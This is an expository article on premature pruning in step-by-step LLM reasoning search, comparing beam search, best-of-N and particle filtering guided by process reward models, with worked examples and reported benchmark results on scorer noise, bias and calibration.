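# Premature pruning in reasoning search guided by noisy intermediate scores

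## Searching over unfinished solutions with a scoring model

Premature pruning occurs when a step-by-step search drops a partial solution that could still have led to a correct answer, and keeps worse ones, because an unreliable early score ranked it low. The error matters for large language models because a common way to improve their answers is to grow several solutions to a problem at once, score them with a second model as they grow, and abandon the weak ones to use the saved computation on the rest. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as search over partial reasoning states and contrasts it with writing a single solution from start to finish, which leaves little chance of recovering from an early mistake. Statisticians have worked on a closely related problem since the early 1990s. Their particle filter also weights, drops and copies a set of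 candidates as noisy evidence comes in, and much of its theory applies to language models.

### Steps, paths and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the problem and everything written so far, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers usually group the tokens into steps, often one line each. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to start each step on a new line so that a program could separate them. One of their problems asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A solution might call the numerator x, set x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, cross-multiply to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), expand that to 5x = 6x − 14, and end with x = 14. If the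 model expands the right side incorrectly as 6x − 7, the answer comes out as 7 even if every later line follows correctly from the one before.

Because the program picks tokens at random, a second attempt at the same problem can go a different way. A path, which statisticians would call a particle, is one such attempt, finished or unfinished. If x₁ is its first step, x₂ its second, and so on, the probability that the model writes the whole path is p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂), and so on to the end, since each step depends on all the earlier ones. The model may correct a mistake later in the path, but in plain generation it cannot delete what it has written.

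The value of an unfinished path is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer by continuing from that point. A path is viable if it can still lead to a correct answer. One could estimate the value by letting the model finish the path a few hundred times and counting the correct answers, but that takes a lot of compute and requires already knowing the answer. A process reward model (PRM) takes the problem and an unfinished solution and returns a number that stands in for this estimate, using much less compute. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs from outcome reward models, which score only complete solutions.

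Lightman and colleagues built the best-known early PRM by paying people to mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and the labelling stopped at the first wrong step of each solution. They then trained a language model to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step was correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities together. These labels record whether a step is correct, which is not necessarily the same as whether the solution is on the right path, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Other developers train their scorers on final outcomes, so that the score estimates the value directly. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat every PRM as an approximation to the value,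 whatever its training, and ask how much the approximation error harms the search. This is a convenient way to compare all the search methods on the same terms, though the approximation can be poor, especially in the first few steps.

### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N. The model writes N complete solutions independently, the scorer grades them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way. They generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the PRM to select one, which solved 78.2 percent of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The PRM scored every step, but it never stopped a solution early because all the solutions were complete before selection began.

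Best-of-N therefore cannot prune prematurely, though it can still return the wrong solution if the final scores are wrong. It also wastes compute. A solution that goes wrong in its second line uses as much compute as a good one because the model writes it out to the end, and nothing learned from one solution affects any other.

Beam search tries to avoid that waste by selecting after every step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a typical setup. The program holds four partial solutions, and the language model writes up to twelve alternative next steps for each. The PRM ranks the resulting candidates, of which there can be as many as 48. The program keeps the top four, deletes the rest and repeats the process. Beam search is older than PRMs, and its standard form follows the same procedure but ranks partial texts by the probability that the language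 model assigns to them.

Beam search selects paths deterministically, apart from ties, and permanently discards the rest, however small the difference in scores and however doubtful the scores are. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that a partial solution can be safely deleted only on the basis of a sound test, meaning one that never rejects a partial solution that could still succeed, and that learned scores generally offer no such guarantee. The older version of beam search, which ranks paths by the language model's own probabilities, carries the same risk. According to *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), it can irreversibly discard the best path when the model considers worse beginnings more likely than good ones, and best-of-N may then do better because it chooses only among complete answers, though neither method is better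 in every case.

### The particle filter

A particle filter also selects as it goes, but by random draw. The method comes from engineering. *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) is about tracking a hidden state from a series of noisy measurements. In the paper's main example, a target moves across a plane while a fixed observer measures its bearing (direction) with some error, but not its distance. The hidden state is the target's position and velocity.

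The standard tool, the Kalman filter, gives exact answers only when the motion and the measurements are linear and the noise follows a bell curve. A bearing is not a linear function of position, so engineers used an approximation, the extended Kalman filter. Gordon and colleagues instead represented their knowledge of the target by a cloud of a few thousand guesses. At each tick of the clock they moved every guess forward according to the equations of motion, plus a random disturbance. When a new bearing arrived they computed how probable that bearing would be if the guess were true, and used the result as the guess's weight. Then they drew a new cloud from the old one at random, in proportion to weight, so that good guesses tended to appear several times and poor ones to vanish. In a simulated run of 24 measurements this cloud closed in on the target, while the extended Kalman filter went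 badly astray after the thirteenth. (The bearing example needed some extra devices to keep the guesses from all becoming copies of one another, a difficulty that Gordon and colleagues recognised from the start.)

They called the method the bootstrap filter. Others developed similar ideas around the same time. Johansen (2023), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, mentions a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea but no explicit algorithm, and technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993. Statisticians now call the method the particle filter or sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). Johansen lists applications including air traffic control, battery monitoring and a Mars rover. Temfack and Wyse (2024), in *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling*, track an epidemic in the same way. The hidden state is the number of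 people at each stage of infection, and the noisy measurement is the daily count of reported cases.

Researchers were late to apply sequential Monte Carlo to language models. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, used it to make a model's output obey rules of syntax and meaning. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied it to mathematics. They trained a small network on the model's own finished attempts to estimate the value of a partial solution, then resampled unfinished solutions according to those estimates. This avoided the need for human step labels, which Lightman and colleagues had relied on.

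A tracking filter needs measurements, such as radar bearings, but a language model writing a proof has none. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) instead imagine that each step is either accepted or rejected, and that every step was accepted. The PRM's score serves as the probability of acceptance, just as the measurement equation gives the probability of a bearing. The language model replaces the equations of motion because it determines where a path can go next.

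Xu, a member of the same group, argues in the popular account *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning* that the parallel is precise, using the example of a ship navigating through fog with a bad GPS receiver. In a simulation with 500 particles and 200 readings, the filter's average position error was 0.46, against 0.76 for the raw readings. The arithmetic carries over exactly, but the evidence differs. Each GPS reading comes from outside the filter and brings fresh noise, so errors tend to cancel out, and the filter also benefits from a velocity model of how the target moves. A PRM's only input is the text of the path. If it misjudges the first step, the same error may well affect its scores for the second and third, since the first step remains in the text.

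In the version that Golowich and colleagues analyse, the procedure begins with N copies of the problem statement and repeats three operations until every path is complete:

1. Extend. The language model adds one step to each of the N paths, sampling it at random in the ordinary way.
2. Weight. The PRM scores each extended path. The weight of the path is its new score divided by the score it had before the extension.
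3. Resample. The program draws N times, with replacement, from the N paths. On each draw the chance of picking a given path is its weight divided by the total weight. The N paths drawn replace the old set, and all of them start the next round on an equal footing.

A path with a high weight will probably appear two or three times in the new set. The copies share everything up to that point, but the model extends each one separately, so they soon differ. A path with a low weight will probably disappear, though it has some chance of surviving. Drawing independently each time, as in operation 3, is called multinomial resampling. There are other rules, and many filters also skip resampling until the weights become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size. The filter needs a moderate amount of computation. Puri and colleagues note that if the computer stores its work on shared beginnings,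 the filter generates about as much text as best-of-N with the same N. The PRM calls add to this.

What the filter aims at is a particular probability distribution over finished solutions, the target distribution. Take a complete solution x, let p(x) be the probability that the language model writes it, and let r(x) be its reward, for instance 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The target gives x the probability

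p(x) · r(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) · r(x) over all possible solutions and serves to make the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 0 or 1, Z is simply the model's overall chance of solving the problem, and the target is the model's own output with the wrong answers struck out. If the model writes one correct proof three times as often as another, the target keeps that ratio of three to one. The definition covers more than mathematics: Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, cast several quite different tasks in this form, including the automated search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

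The target also determines the right proportions for unfinished solutions. Summing p(x) · r(x) over all the ways of completing a given beginning gives the probability of that beginning times its value. So among beginnings of a given length, the right proportions are (probability under the model) × (value). A filter that knew the true values could keep its paths in these proportions at every step. A real filter has only the PRM's estimate of the value, so it keeps them approximately in proportion to (probability under the model) × (score).

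This also explains the division in operation 2. After the last resampling, the paths already reflect their old scores, so multiplying by the new score alone would count the early steps twice. Dividing by the old score prevents this. Over a whole run, a path's weight is multiplied by score 2 / score 1, then score 3 / score 2, and so on. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final reward divided by a starting score that is the same for every path. Feng and colleagues rely on a general theorem that, provided the last reward is right, the filter's estimates of totals under p(x) · r(x) are correct on average whatever the intermediate scores were.

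That result holds only on average. A wrong early score can cancel out later only for a path that is still in the set, and a single run with eight or thirty-two paths may have lost every path that mattered. Versions of the method also differ in their target. Puri and colleagues require acceptance at every step, so their target multiplies p(x) by all of the step scores instead of a final reward. The algorithm they run picks a path with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For scores between 0 and 1, this makes the best path at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst to be picked on any one draw.

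### Eight paths and a misleading scorer

A small example shows how the lottery helps. Suppose a problem has two possible first steps. Route A is an unusual substitution that makes the rest fairly easy, and paths that start with it succeed with probability 0.5. Route B is a standard expansion that looks sound line by line, but paths that start with it succeed with probability only 0.1. The model has written eight first steps, two taking route A and six taking route B. Suppose also that the PRM ranks the routes in the wrong order, scoring every A path 0.4 and every B path 0.8.

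Xu reports a mathematics problem on which a PRM scored the first step of a wrong solution at 0.9453 and the first step of the right one at 0.5156.

Beam search that keeps four paths ranks all six B paths above both A paths, so it keeps four B paths and discards both A paths. It would do so on every repetition of the experiment.

In the particle filter, the two A paths have a total weight of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the six B paths have a total of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, so each draw picks an A path with probability 0.8/5.6, or one in seven. With multinomial resampling the eight draws are independent, so the chance that all of them miss route A is (6/7)⁸, about 0.29. Puri and colleagues' exponential rule reduces this chance to about 0.20 because it makes the weights for scores of 0.4 and 0.8 less unequal.

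| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Paths after step one | 2 | 6 |
| True chance of success | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Misleading score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Survivors in a beam of four | 0 | 4 |
| Average copies after multinomial resampling | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Average copies if the scores equalled the true chances | 5 | 3 |

The last row shows how the filter should work when scores are accurate. Route A would get five of the eight places on average, and the chance of losing it altogether would be (3/8)⁸, or about one in 2,500. The misleading PRM instead cut route A's share of the paths from a quarter to a seventh. The lottery therefore reduces the damage from a bad score but doesn't remove it.

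How much this matters depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose there is no further selection, beam search writes two continuations for each of its four survivors, and every method ends up with eight finished solutions. If nothing had interfered after step one, as in best-of-N, at least one of the eight would be correct with probability 0.87. Beam search gets 0.57 and the particle filter about 0.75, both worse than leaving the paths alone. Had the scores been accurate, the particle filter would have reached 0.97. (The program must still recognise the correct solution among the eight, which is a separate problem.)

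Later scores can correct the error if at least one A path has survived. Suppose the PRM scores the second step accurately, giving A paths 0.5 and B paths 0.1. An A path's weight is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and a B path's is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A single A path among seven B paths would hold 59 percent of the total weight, and the next resampling would probably make several copies of it. In the 29 percent of runs where no A path survived, all eight B paths get the same weight, so the accurate score has no effect on resampling.

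## What a score on an unfinished solution measures, and how it errs

In the eight-path example, the scorer misestimated the chance that a path would end in a correct answer. Developers train real PRMs to estimate at least three different things, and many PRMs do not estimate that chance. A scorer can estimate one of these things accurately and still rank paths badly by another.

### Correct so far, likely to succeed, or still possible

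Human labels like those that Lightman and colleagues collected record whether each step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines this exactly. A step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and a partial solution counts as wrong from its first wrong step onwards, whatever comes later. A scorer trained on such labels in effect detects the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also labels steps only up to the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" would mean for a step that follows properly from a false statement.

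The value of an unfinished solution depends instead on the answer that the model is likely to reach from it. To train a PRM to estimate this value, developers need labels for unfinished solutions. *FunPRM* (2026), which deals with computer code, describes the usual label as the fraction of K sampled completions that succeed.

The value of an unfinished solution depends on which model will continue it. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a PRM receives no information about that model. On MATH500, the 500 competition-style problems that Lightman and colleagues used, Llama-3.2-1B succeeds on 23 percent of single attempts and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 80 percent. The average value before any steps are written is therefore 0.23 for one model and 0.80 for the other, but a PRM that sees only the problem must give both the same score. Some training schemes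 also mix in other quantities, such as one described in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which adds a bonus for progress since the previous step, measured with a second, reference model.

Viability is the loosest of the three, since it requires only that some continuation lead to a correct solution. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, treat the PRM's score as the probability that such a continuation exists. The value instead averages over what the model would write next. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models when a path stops being viable because it enters a "wrong state" from which it can no longer reach the answer.

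Whether an unfinished solution is viable depends heavily on what counts as success. Cinquin and colleagues require a correct answer and valid steps on the way to it. Under that rule, one wrong step makes a solution unviable, while a beginning with no errors stays viable as long as there is room to write more, because later steps can ignore a useless line and solve the problem from scratch. Viability is then equivalent to step correctness. If only the answer counts, nearly every beginning is viable, since a continuation could retract the mistake and start again. A search needs a definition that accounts for how many continuations it can run. If a path has value v, the probability that at least one of n independent continuations reaches a correct answer is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. A path with a value of 0.02 therefore has a 15 percent chance of success with eight continuations and a 73 percent chance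 with 64.

Suppose the problem is to count the ways to cover a 2 × 10 board with dominoes. The answer is 89. A quick method is to let T(n) be the number of coverings of a 2 × n board and use T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2), starting from T(1) = 1 and T(2) = 2. The table compares three partial solutions, with invented values for a small model that often miscounts but sometimes checks its work.

| Beginning | Steps correct so far | Value | Can any continuation reach 89? | Can one do so with every step valid? |
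|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to list all coverings one by one | Yes | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Right recurrence, but T(2) = 3 | No | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| Right recurrence, T(2) = 2 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |

The slip in the middle row gives 123 unless the model catches it. A perfect judge of step correctness would score the first and third beginnings the same, and a beam of two guided by that judge would drop the slip and keep the list, even though the slip is fifteen times as likely to end in 89. The judge is right about the steps, but the search uses its scores to predict which beginnings will succeed, which step correctness doesn't measure. This matters even more for a particle filter, because neither step correctness nor viability would keep its paths in the right proportions.

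### Noise, bias and overconfidence

Now suppose that a PRM does aim at the value and misses. The misses come in four kinds, which do different damage.

Random noise is error that varies unpredictably from one score to the next. A finished PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the randomness comes from other sources, such as the training labels and the wording of the step. If the true value is 0.5 and the label is the fraction of successes in 16 continuations, the label has a standard deviation of 0.125. Two partial solutions with true values of 0.5 and 0.4 will get labels in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reports that scores can also vary substantially when only the surface phrasing changes. Averaging over more continuations per label, or over the scores of several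 paraphrases of the same step, reduces these errors with the square root of the number averaged.

A constant bias adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change their order or affect beam search. It does affect a filter that weights paths in proportion to their scores. If two paths have true values of 0.5 and 0.1 but scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the better path's advantage in weight falls from five to one to less than two to one. Under the exponential rule of Puri and colleagues, the added constant cancels because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. Averaging scores does not reduce a constant bias, but anyone who has measured the bias can subtract it.

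The damaging kind of error is a bias that similar paths share. The scorer in the eight-path example undervalued every path that began with the unusual substitution, and sampling more such paths would not have removed the error. If scores have a shared error of standard deviation b and an independent error of standard deviation e, the average of n of them has an error of √(b² + e²/n). With b and e both at 0.2, a single score is off by about 0.28, the average of sixteen by 0.21, and the average of a thousand still by 0.20. Rescaling the scores does not help either, since correcting the bias requires knowing which approach the scorer misjudges. Shared bias is also the error that most easily reverses the order of two whole families of paths. Length bias, which Pan and colleagues list among the recurring faults of reward models, is a familiar example. If long solutions score well for being long,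 all the short ones are ranked too low.

Overconfident scores differ from each other more than the true values do. If two paths have values of 0.6 and 0.4 and the scorer returns 0.95 and 0.05, the order is right, but the filter gives the first path nineteen times the weight of the second instead of one and a half times. The filter then behaves much like beam search. Averaging several overconfident scores gives another overconfident score. Rescaling the scores towards the middle can help if the exaggeration is about the same everywhere.

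### Search against best-of-N on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in practice. They ran the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its companion PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. They compared several searches that use intermediate scores with best-of-N, which took eight complete solutions and returned the one whose last step scored highest.

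The greedy search keeps only the best of 6 or 20 candidates at each step. The beam search keeps four paths and samples six next steps for each. Monte Carlo tree search tries a step, has the model finish the solution, and passes the final score back to the steps that led there. Best-first search extends the highest-scoring unfinished path in the tree.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
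|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote among the same eight answers | 71.4 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, four paths | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |
| At least one of the eight answers correct | 79.8 | 82 |

No search beat best-of-N. The beam search came within a point of it, which is not a statistically significant difference, but generated two and a half times as much text. Greedy search, which always keeps the next step with the highest score, was slightly but significantly worse, and choosing from 20 candidates did not help. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until a better score seems unlikely to be worth the extra computation. It reached 70.5 or 71.4 percent, depending on how heavily it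 penalized that computation. If the scores had been accurate, searching harder for the highest one should have improved the results.

Best-first search finished a solution in only about half of its runs, so its 46 percent reflects unfinished runs as well as bad scores. Monte Carlo tree search has a low mean because of one test set, the science and engineering part of a general-knowledge test, where it scored 31.7 percent against 74.0 for best-of-N. On the other 22 sets it averaged 73.0 against 72.6, and it had the best average rank of all the searches. Unlike the other searches, it uses only the scores of finished paths, and it takes eleven times as much compute as best-of-N.

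The last row shows that the scorer misses correct answers even at the end of a solution. The model had written at least one correct answer among its eight in 79.8 percent of cases, but the PRM picked a correct one in only 72.7 percent of cases, 1.3 points better than a plain majority vote. The 79.8 percent figure slightly overstates the model's ability, since some of the sets are multiple-choice and eight guesses among four or five options often include the right one.

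Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the PRM's score at a given step and whether that solution's final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They conclude that the PRM estimates the chance of success poorly and that its early scores are the least reliable.

The conclusion is probably right, but the fall from 0.5 to 0.37 is weak evidence for it. Early in a solution the outcome is still undecided, so even a perfect scorer would correlate imperfectly with it. If the scores equal the true values, their correlation with the outcome is the standard deviation of the values divided by √(m(1 − m)), where m is the average success rate. In the eight-path example, a scorer that gave the true values, 0.5 for route A and 0.1 for route B, would have a correlation of only 0.43. The solutions averaged 9.7 steps,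 so the figure for ten steps before the end comes only from longer-than-average solutions, presumably to harder problems.

The correlation near the end is more informative. By then the answer is nearly settled, so a good scorer should come close to 1, but the PRM reached 0.5. A scorer can also get a fair correlation just by recognising easy problems, so neither figure shows how well the PRM ranks competing paths on the same problem, which is all a search needs it to do.

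The PRM did worse on average outside its training domains, though results varied considerably between problem sets. Its developers trained it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. The correlation was considerably higher on these two than on the other sets taken together, except about thirty steps before the end, where both were low. For the score of the last step, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K. Among the sets the PRM had not trained on, it was 0.70 on simple word problems and 0.67 on contest problems, but only 0.31 on algebra questions and 0.35 on university science problems. A scorer may therefore be fairly safe on unfamiliar problems that resemble its training data, but nobody can say in advance which ones do.

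These findings come from one model and one PRM, though Cinquin and colleagues expect them to hold for any PRM with the same faults.

### Early scores that predict later scores

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that PRM scores are reliable early enough to prune in the middle of a step. The method generates the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate step, scores these fragments, and completes only the high-scoring ones. The fragments' scores correlated with those of the completed steps at 0.78 after 32 tokens and at more than 0.9 after 64. The method cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9, without loss of accuracy according to the paper.

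They also prove a bound. If N candidates compete, the probability of dropping the best one is at most

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ²/4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest gap in expected fragment score between the best candidate and any rival, and σ is the size of the noise. With 64 candidates and a gap six times the noise, this is below one percent. With a gap twice the noise it comes to 23, which tells us nothing about a probability. The proof assumes that the noise is independent from one candidate to the next and that the fragment scores have, on average, the same order as the final ones. A bias shared by similar paths breaks the first assumption and often the second.

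The larger difficulty is that "best", in the proof and in the correlations, means scored highest by the same PRM once the step is complete, whether or not the answer is correct. A PRM that undervalues an unusual substitution after 32 tokens will probably undervalue it after 200, and the two scores will agree closely. Cheshmi and colleagues explain the correlation with a simple model in which every token contributes an independent random amount to the score. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L is then √(τ/L), so a correlation of 0.8 needs 64 percent of the step. But this formula describes the overlap between a part and the whole, and it would hold even if the amounts were pure chance, unrelated to the mathematics.

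Two scores can correlate highly with each other and still differ widely in how well they correlate with correctness. Suppose the fragment's score correlates at 0.9 with the completed step's score, which correlates at 0.37 with correctness, the figure Cinquin and colleagues found ten steps from the end. The fragment's score could then correlate with correctness anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.74. If the fragment contains no information that the full score lacks, the correlation is 0.9 × 0.37, or 0.33.

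Early pruning had mixed effects on the accuracy of final answers. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH500, pruning after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. At 64 tokens the loss was over 4 points with few candidates and under half a point with 16 or more, and at 128 tokens it was small for every number of candidates. Qwen2.5-3B also lost 3 to 6 points at 32 tokens, but at 128 tokens it gained 3.5 to 7.3 points over ordinary beam search, which scored complete steps.

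That gain is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the completed step's score were the standard of quality, pruning on a partial step could at best match pruning on the full step. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection frees places in the beam for new candidates. Full-step scores may also have been a poor guide for this model, so replacing them with slightly different scores did no harm. Either way, the experiments support early rejection at 64 tokens or more for saving computation, but they don't show how often the PRM was right. Cheshmi and colleagues warn that the method can discard what would have become the best candidate on tasks where quality becomes clear late, such as writing code with backtracking.

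### Calibration

A direct test compares each score with the value, estimated by letting the model complete the same unfinished solution many times. Park and colleagues did this with six language models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer that Cinquin and colleagues used. They report the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting the scores into bins, taking the absolute difference between the average score and the actual success rate in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. A perfectly calibrated scorer has an error of zero.

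On MATH500 the error ranged from 0.10 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 0.28 for Llama-3.2-1B, and on AIME problems from 0.24 to 0.51. Nearly all of it was overestimation, including a cluster of cases where the PRM's score was close to 1 but the model almost always failed. Park and colleagues call this overconfidence, but in a filter it shrinks the gaps between paths, unlike the errors described above, which exaggerate them. When paths with values of 0.5 and 0.1 score 0.95 and 0.80, their weights are almost equal and resampling barely favours the better one.

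The proposed remedy is to retrain the last layer of the PRM on success rates from 500 training problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success probability, for instance a value that the true probability should exceed nine times in ten. The worst error on AIME, for a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Simpler methods that stretch or shift all scores by the same rule did less well, because they work only if the PRM errs in the same direction everywhere. The retrained layer can adjust for the kind of question and the position in the solution.

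Park and colleagues note that best-of-N and beam search do not need calibrated scores, since they use only the order of the scores. This does not extend to the particle filter, where the ratios matter. Calibration also matters for deciding how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one correct answer with probability C takes about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. With the original scores, this rule almost always stopped after one attempt, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23 percent of MATH500. With calibrated scores, it used 64 percent of the 64 allowed attempts and solved 46 percent, close to the 48 percent solved using all 64.

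A scorer can have a small calibration error without being useful for choosing between paths. One that gave every partial solution the average success rate would have no calibration error but could not rank them, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. On AIME, Llama-3.2-1B succeeds about once in 240 attempts, so always predicting a success rate near zero would give about the same error as the calibrated scorer's 0.004.

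The size of the error also depends on the details of the measurement. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, report an error of 0.77 for the same pairing of model, scorer and benchmark that gave Park and colleagues 0.51. They fit the whole range of quantiles at once, so a higher quantile can never fall below a lower one. This cut the calibration error on AIME by 52 percent on average, against 25 percent for their version of the earlier method, but the error for the pairing that started at 0.77 was still 0.42. They note that calibration inherits the ranking ability of the original PRM and cannot recover unreliable signals. Recalibration can remove constant bias and a good part of the overconfidence. It can remove a bias shared by similar paths only to the extent that the PRM's internal representation of the text shows which paths are affected.

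### Scores with an estimate of their own reliability

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM to output a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which indicates how reliable μ is. Together they define a probability distribution over the true value, with standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For a score of 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.26 when κ = 2 and 0.06 when κ = 50.

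The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each beginning. Li and colleagues object that standard training treats that fraction as the exact value. The objection is only partly right, because the usual loss is, up to a constant factor, the likelihood of seeing that many successes in 16 trials, and so it already pulls the score towards the right average. But it cannot represent how uncertain the score is. The new loss favours distributions that make the observed count likely, and an extra term penalises a high κ where μ differs from the observed fraction.

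In tests on mathematics questions with images, all the scorers chose from the same 16 solutions per question. Using the new scores and marking down solutions with many uncertain steps beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The ability to spot wrong steps hardly changed, which suggests that the gain came from identifying which scores to discount.

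Li and colleagues used the uncertainty to control the search. Their program generates a few solutions and stops if the top solution's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it cuts another high-scoring solution at an uncertain step and generates new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this saved 17 to 34 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by one or two points. The same program did worse with a standard PRM and √(μ(1 − μ)) as a substitute measure of uncertainty, reaching 22.4 percent on one benchmark compared with 26.0 percent for the original.

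A reliability estimate of this kind can catch a shared bias if the training data contained similar paths on which the score and the count differed. If the training data lacked that kind of path, the scorer was not trained to lower its reliability estimate there, and it may rate a wrong score as reliable.

### Scores that allow for repair

The domino example had a path with a wrong line and a decent chance of recovery. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* addresses that case. Its scorer estimates for each step a break probability, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes an earlier error. The score is the probability that the reasoning is currently sound:

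(sound before) × (1 − break) + (unsound before) × repair.

Suppose the line T(2) = 3 has a break probability of 0.9, so the score drops from 1 to 0.1. If the next line checks the 2 × 2 board and corrects the value, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the score rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. Under the first-error convention, it would have stayed below 0.1. Because each score depends on all earlier steps, the developers can train on both human step labels for the intermediate states and right-or-wrong labels for the last one.

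For pruning, the most useful result is the comparison of step labels with outcome labels. Accuracy in beam search fell 12.5 points below the full method's with step labels alone, and 2.7 points below it with outcome labels alone. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step, the drop was 7.5 points with step labels alone and 9.6 with outcome labels alone. The amounts of data were unequal, because training used a fifth of the human labels and about three outcome examples for each of those. Even so, the result fits the domino table: a scorer learns more of what a search needs from outcome labels, and step labels help it find mistakes.

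Because of this mismatch, a conventional PRM trained on step labels can make beam search less accurate than not searching at all. Qwen3-1.7B solves 65.8 percent of MATH500 in a single attempt. Accuracy rose to 76.0 percent when the PRM only chose among finished solutions (best-of-N), but fell to between 59.8 and 62.3 percent when it guided a beam search. The scorer with break and repair probabilities reached 78.3 percent in best-of-N and up to 79.8 percent in beam search, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 75.8 percent. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

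The method counts a repair only after the model has written it. Right after the slip, the domino path scores 0.1 although its value is 0.30, and a beam search that prunes at that point drops the path before the model can correct the slip.

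## How a good path comes to be discarded

Whether the search is wrong to drop the domino path, which has a value of 0.30, depends on what it keeps instead. If it keeps only paths worth 0.95, it loses almost nothing by dropping this one. If it keeps the attempt to list every covering, worth 0.02, a misleading score has made it give up a fair chance for a very poor one.

Pruning is premature when the scores rank two paths in the wrong order, so the search drops one that could still reach a correct answer with the remaining compute and keeps one of lower value. The size of the error is the difference in value between the two paths, so dropping a path worth 0.51 to keep one worth 0.50 hardly matters. A particle filter can also lose a well-scored path through an unlucky draw, but that loss comes from resampling and would happen with a perfect scorer too.

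### Other ways to miss the answer

A search can also fail because the model never generates a viable next step, and a better scorer cannot fix this. If each sampled step is viable with probability 0.125, eight samples contain no viable step 34 percent of the time, and sixteen samples contain none 12 percent of the time.

In other runs, a correct solution survives to the end but loses to a wrong one in the final choice. Best-of-N prunes nothing, so such losses account for the whole gap between 79.8 and 72.7 percent in the best-of-8 runs of Cinquin and colleagues.

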